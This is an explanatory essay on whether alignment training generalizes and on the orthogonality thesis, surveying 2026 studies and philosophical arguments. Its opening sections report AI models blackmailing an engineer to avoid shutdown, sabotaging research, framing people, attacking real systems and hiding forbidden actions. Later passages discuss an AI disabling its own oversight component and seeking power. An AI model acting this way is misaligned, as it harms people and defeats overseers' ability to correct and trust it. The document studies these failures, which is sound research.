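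A model can revert to its earlier behavior without further training if it meets a situation that its alignment training never covered. Researchers at Anthropic gave this explanation for why their Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' alignment training had consisted of conversations, whereas the test gave them tools and a task. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In one version of the test, Claude behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its alignment training had become tied to the Claude character and only partly affected its behavior as other characters.

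### Can later training reshape a disposition?

The same researchers then tried to change Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour by training it on different data. The scores below are averages over three tests, in which the model is tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
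| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with that reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice conversations resembled the test much less, since the person had to make the decision and the AI used no tools, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger about an AI's own dilemmas. The quality of the advice also mattered, as the rate of harmful choices rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

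Separate audits showed a clearer difference between the methods. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct in the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of relying on the test. It was trained on similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

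Changing what the model expects of AIs also helped. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

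OpenAI had less success with the artificial documents about good and bad AIs that Tice and colleagues used. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers added about 340 million tokens of these documents to the training of a model the size of o4-mini, then trained it to reason. The documents affected the model's answers to questions much like those they described. On more realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AIs mostly scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad AIs. On agentic tasks, neither differed reliably from a model trained without such documents.

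One reason for the difference may be the training that followed the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents and demonstrations of good conduct worked much better together. Their documents explained why an AI should accept being replaced, and their tests gave models a chance to use harmful means to prevent their own replacement. Combining documents and demonstrations cut harmful choices from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither alone came close to those reductions. So changing what a model expects of AIs may have little lasting effect unless later training builds on it.

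By December 2026, Anthropic had used its newer methods on several generations of models. Even so, Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These observations are compatible with the May results, because the advice experiment shows that training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, while Lindsey's remark concerns how often it does so in practice.

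Some later work is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a model's broader goals are much harder to measure.

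The model that training starts from can make a large difference. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character, but the results for other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The models may also have started with different dispositions, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate this explanation from the other two.

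## What is left of the orthogonality thesis?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims: that certain agents could exist, that they would be no harder to build than others, and that training leaves goals and ability unrelated. The evidence affects each claim differently, so the whole thesis need not be false even if a learner's biases help decide which goals training gives it.

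### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. His main reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. He allows for a few gaps, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and then want to do it. If Hume was correct that beliefs alone can't motivate, the discovery would affect what the agent did only if it already wanted to do right. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom explains how the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent and never form the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design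 might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet pursued whatever goal its designers chose.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly objects that these replies depend on assumptions a critic could reject. But a critic who rejects them then has to show that every possible highly intelligent design would form such beliefs and act on them.

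Bostrom also defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could be brilliant at getting his operations moved to Tuesdays, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

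The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity relies on two premises that can't be combined. In their view, the premise that AI will escape human control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at choosing means. Yudkowsky answers such worries about definitions by saying that if a system could build vast structures around stars, it wouldn't matter whether we called it intelligent. His answer works if skill at choosing means is enough to gain that much power, which the usual argument would need to show.

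### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, no agent could function if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He sets aside goals this complex, along with goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

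Armstrong begins with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which accepts any reward signal. Nobody could build AIXI, so he imagines asking a similarly impractical super-agent to design a real-world agent with some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must say that the super-agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even with a million years and every reason to succeed. This shows how much a critic has to claim, but it doesn't prove the critic wrong, because if such an agent were impossible, everyone who tried to design one would fail.

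*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects to using AIXI at all. Because AIXI's performance depends on its reference machine, the paper concludes that intelligence is never independent of its embodiment. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as pure intelligence, but a weaker objection to the thesis, which requires only that some suitable embodiment exists for each goal.

Armstrong has a better argument based on an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. Suppose an AI of ordinary human ability has goal G and access to an oracle. The AI uses the oracle to predict what each option would lead to and picks the best one for G, so the pair pursues G with superhuman foresight. An oracle that could predict how much fruit the foraging robot would find in each valley could also predict how many clouds it would see from each hill. A critic must therefore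 deny that anyone could build an oracle, or explain why its answers would be useful for only some goals. The oracle might need values of its own to become capable, but the argument would still work if those values didn't stop it from answering accurately.

Armstrong also points out that people can put all their ability into tasks they don't care about, for example if someone holds a gun to their head. He suggests building the gunman and the hostage into one AI, with a simple component that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes the rest of the system for falling short. But the part that does the thinking would still want to survive, and might try to disable the component that threatens it. The system would then pursue G only while the threat worked, unless the thinking part came to want G for its own sake, as Armstrong expects a humanlike one would.

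He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent systems people might build. The systems might all end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. Or large categories of goals might be impossible for them to have, which he calls incompleteness. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would do everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his arguments against incompleteness are weaker.

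### Possible, cheap or likely

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments mostly support weak orthogonality, and they make a good case for it.

Strong orthogonality is about cost, and Jessica Taylor, who raised the duality of beliefs and values, expresses it in terms of code length. If L is the length of the shortest program that does a job, the claim is roughly

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + *c*

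where *c* is a constant for connecting the two parts. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits, a description of cloud counting takes 2,000 and the connection takes 500. A cloud-counting agent should then take about 1,002,500 bits. If every such agent needed another 300,000 bits to stop it from noticing that counting clouds was pointless, strong orthogonality would be false. Yudkowsky accepts that a defect of this kind would count against him.

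A goal can also need fewer bits than the formula predicts. If the agent already has a concept of clouds because it forecasts rain, its goal might need only 100 bits to refer to that concept. Taylor takes this as evidence against strong orthogonality, since it makes some pairings more natural than others. But Yudkowsky's wording rules out only extra difficulty, so it allows for this. Code length also doesn't measure running time, which is a more serious limitation. A short program that took a billion years to choose its first action would not be an intelligent agent in any useful sense.

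The remaining claim is that training makes goals and ability unrelated, so that learning how capable a system is tells us nothing about what it wants:

P(goal | ability) = P(goal)

This doesn't follow from the other two. If a random process favoured short programs as Solomonoff's prior does, every extra bit in a goal's description would halve its probability, even if strong orthogonality were true. Bostrom himself expects simple goals, such as calculating digits of pi, to be easier to build into an AI than human values. And if nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with people, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, that preference alone could link ability with friendly goals.

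Some readers seem to take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In an informal poll reported in the essay, 14 of 16 people said it implied little or no relationship between them. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. Both samples are tiny, and an early comment may have influenced the second poll. The confusion is understandable, though, because "orthogonal" can mean "uncorrelated" in statistics.

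In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Richard Ngo describes a version of the orthogonality thesis in which one part of training builds intelligence and another builds goals, and developers could vary either greatly without much affecting the other. The CoinRun agents are a counterexample to a strict version, since the same rewards gave them both the ability to cross levels and the goal of reaching the end. Ngo accepts the claim, though only as a rough simplification, because some changes to training mainly affect ability and others mainly affect goals. The experiment with artificial documents about AI fits this view, since it changed the models' choices far more than their test scores.

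### Do values stay fixed as a mind learns more?

Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Her main arguments concern the duality of beliefs and values, the limits of real reasoners, and the concepts those reasoners use.

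An agent of modest ability can't calculate expected utility in a complicated world, so its preferences are likely to be inconsistent. Suppose a robot prefers figs to pears, pears to plums and plums to figs, and will pay one token for each trade up. A trader could give it a pear for its plum, then a fig for the pear, then the plum for the fig, leaving it with the plum it started with and three fewer tokens. More capable agents should learn to avoid such losses, so Taylor expects their preferences to become more consistent. This connects intelligence to values, but it affects the form of the preferences more than their content, because a robot can want fruit or clouds with equal consistency. Bostrom adds that an agent has little reason to remove every inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet such traders.

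Taylor also uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a growing number of programs place bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, and their probabilities can settle at different values depending on how the method starts. Before settling, they change as the method makes them consistent with its other probabilities. Taylor suspects that an advanced agent's values would behave similarly, changing as it thinks but not converging on a single answer. The analogy is suggestive, but logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't show that a designer couldn't give an agent a fixed utility function.

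Taylor's argument about concepts is harder to answer. An agent represents its goal using its concepts, which change as it learns. Suppose the robot wants fruit, then learns enough biology to grow fruit cells in a tank. Its original goal may not determine whether a tank of cells counts as fruit. The robot needs some way to decide, and it will face more such decisions as it learns more. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts. If each translation takes extra machinery, goals about everyday objects will require more machinery than their original descriptions suggest, while a goal about digits of pi may need much less translation.

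Yudkowsky says that strong orthogonality would be false if only some goals, such as kindness to all thinking creatures, could stay the same without special difficulty as an agent reflected on itself. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals are stable in powerful systems, perhaps those about the system's own sensory data, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

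*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* (2026) claims that the orthogonality thesis is false because an agent can only have goals it has the concepts for. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job, because it has no concept of one. Even a superintelligence is smaller than the world, so some goals would be too large for it to represent. But Bostrom and Armstrong already exclude goals that are too complex for the agent, and a commenter notes that Yudkowsky's formulation allows for the difficulty of the goal itself. The essay is stronger on which goals are likely, where it argues that selection shapes an agent's goals and its model of the world together.

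### The cost of keeping goals separate

Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that efficient learners merge their goals with their capabilities. His argument is about building an agent that can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running, not about designing an agent for any one chosen goal. In the most flexible design, one component predicts the results of actions, another scores those results, and a planner uses both. Changing the goal means replacing only the scoring component. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn directly which action to take, so the goal affects everything they learn.

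Suppose planning from scratch takes a million simulated outcomes per decision. Training a habit for one goal takes as much computation as 500 million simulated outcomes, after which each decision takes almost none. The habit uses less computation overall after 500 decisions, but if the goal changes every 100 decisions, planning takes 100 million simulated outcomes per goal and retraining takes the equivalent of 500 million. A learner that keeps the same goal therefore benefits from merging goal and skill, while one whose goal often changes does better to keep them separate. A merged learner can also ignore facts irrelevant to its goal, so it has less to learn, just as exploring for one known reward takes less exploration than preparing for any reward.

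But this doesn't make one goal harder to train than another. A designer could train a merged cloud counter as easily as a merged fruit collector if the tasks were equally hard. Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is about the design of agents, and Millidge agreed to make the distinction clearer. His argument is a good reason not to expect a trained system to accept a new goal without changes to its skills, but it doesn't refute the thesis. Another commenter suggested that large pretrained models can pursue any goal people might plausibly have, which would make them more flexible than a merged specialist but less flexible than a system that could take on any goal.

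### Does competition favour minds that value intelligence?

In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that competition would work against it. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of greater ability are more than means to other ends. It argues that an agent that wants paperclips has to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its theories of the world improve, resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. On this view, a rival that values intelligence for its own sake would have an advantage.

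Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that an agent that wants paperclips can seek intelligence as a means, and can stop when more of it would no longer help. Suppose the robot has 100 hours and starts by collecting one piece of fruit an hour, and each hour it spends studying the valley adds 0.02 to that rate. If it studies for 25 hours, it collects 75 × 1.5, or about 112 pieces. A robot that loves learning and studies for 80 hours collects only 20 × 2.6, or 52 pieces. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which swims around as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

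The essay responds that an agent might not foresee when intelligence will be useful. The forgetful bird that needed a reward for novelty supports this, but a bird that could see its food and plan far enough ahead did best with a reward only for eating. The selection argument is therefore strongest for limited agents and weaker for the highly capable ones it is meant to address.

Success in competition doesn't always require intelligence either. A commenter points out that ants do very well by fitting their surroundings closely, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might defeat a few clever ones. The reply is that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the kind of contest.

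People choose which AI systems to train, copy and sell, so these systems don't compete in the wild. *The Selfish Machine* compares this to domestication, in which breeders may select for docility and obedience, so a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI. It agrees that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

In an essay, lumpenspace acknowledges that a single system with a narrow goal might win early and suppress its rivals, but argues that it would still need great intelligence to stay in control. However, a system can need intelligence to keep control without valuing it as a final goal. An agent that cares about paperclips would also have a reason to protect that goal from change, because a later version with different values would make fewer paperclips.

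The essay says its conclusion would change if, for example, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Without such experiments, it relies mostly on analogies with evolution and human history. It gives a reason to doubt that all goals are equally likely to survive competition, but not to think narrow goals are impossible.

### A learner that must value novelty

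Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden. Suppose he is partly right, and no robot can learn much unless it finds novelty rewarding. The robot could still have another goal. In the table, it gets one point for each unit of novelty, plus one point for either each piece of fruit or each cloud, depending on its other goal.

| Trip | Novelty | Fruit | Clouds | Total for a fruit collector | Total for a cloud counter |
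|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| River | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Hill | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The fruit-collecting robot goes to the river and the cloud-counting robot goes to the hill, though both value novelty equally. If a robot could want, avoid or ignore each of 20 features of the world, one that values novelty could also have any of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sets of other preferences.

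How much a further goal affects behavior depends on the strength of the built-in value. If novelty counted ten times as much, the cave would score 30 and both robots would go there, whatever else they wanted. They might go elsewhere once the cave became familiar, but if they kept finding new caves, their further goals might hardly affect what they did. Some goals, such as never encountering anything new, would also conflict directly with the built-in value.

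A required love of novelty would therefore narrow weak orthogonality a little. A capable learner could not start with counting clouds as its only final goal, but it could still have that goal among others. If its love of novelty could fade after it had learned enough, it might eventually want only to count clouds.

Under strong orthogonality, the code for valuing novelty would be part of the code that intelligence requires, and it would be the same for every further goal. The formula would still hold for goals compatible with valuing novelty, but it would fail for goals that needed extra machinery to prevent conflict with it.

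The claim that goals and ability are unrelated would be false, because if we knew that a system was a capable learner, we would also know that it had valued novelty, at least while it was learning. But we still wouldn't know whether it wanted fruit, clouds or something else.

### Why values need not be friendly

A value that helps a system learn doesn't have to include concern for people. A robot that loves novelty might learn more about frogs by cutting them open than by watching them, and its love of novelty would give it no reason not to do the same to a person. The selection argument doesn't predict friendliness either. According to the essay that makes this argument, the final value, if there is one, is likely to be intelligence itself, and a real superintelligence might not care whether humans survive.

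Armstrong's examples of scientists suggest that people with similar built-in values can have very different morals. Darwin and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii presumably inherited similar drives, but Darwin was humane, while Ishii directed lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army. A handful of famous people can't establish how intelligence and morality are related in general.

A harmless final goal may not be enough to protect people. Bostrom argues that an AI whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi could have reasons to acquire more resources and remove anyone who might interfere. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying an AI, that it won't.

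The orthogonality thesis allows for kind AI as well as hostile AI. Yudkowsky uses it both to argue that people could build a kind AI and to warn that they could fail. Language models can absorb concern for others from human writing, but a learner that acquired its skills from random programs and a reward for novelty would have no such source.
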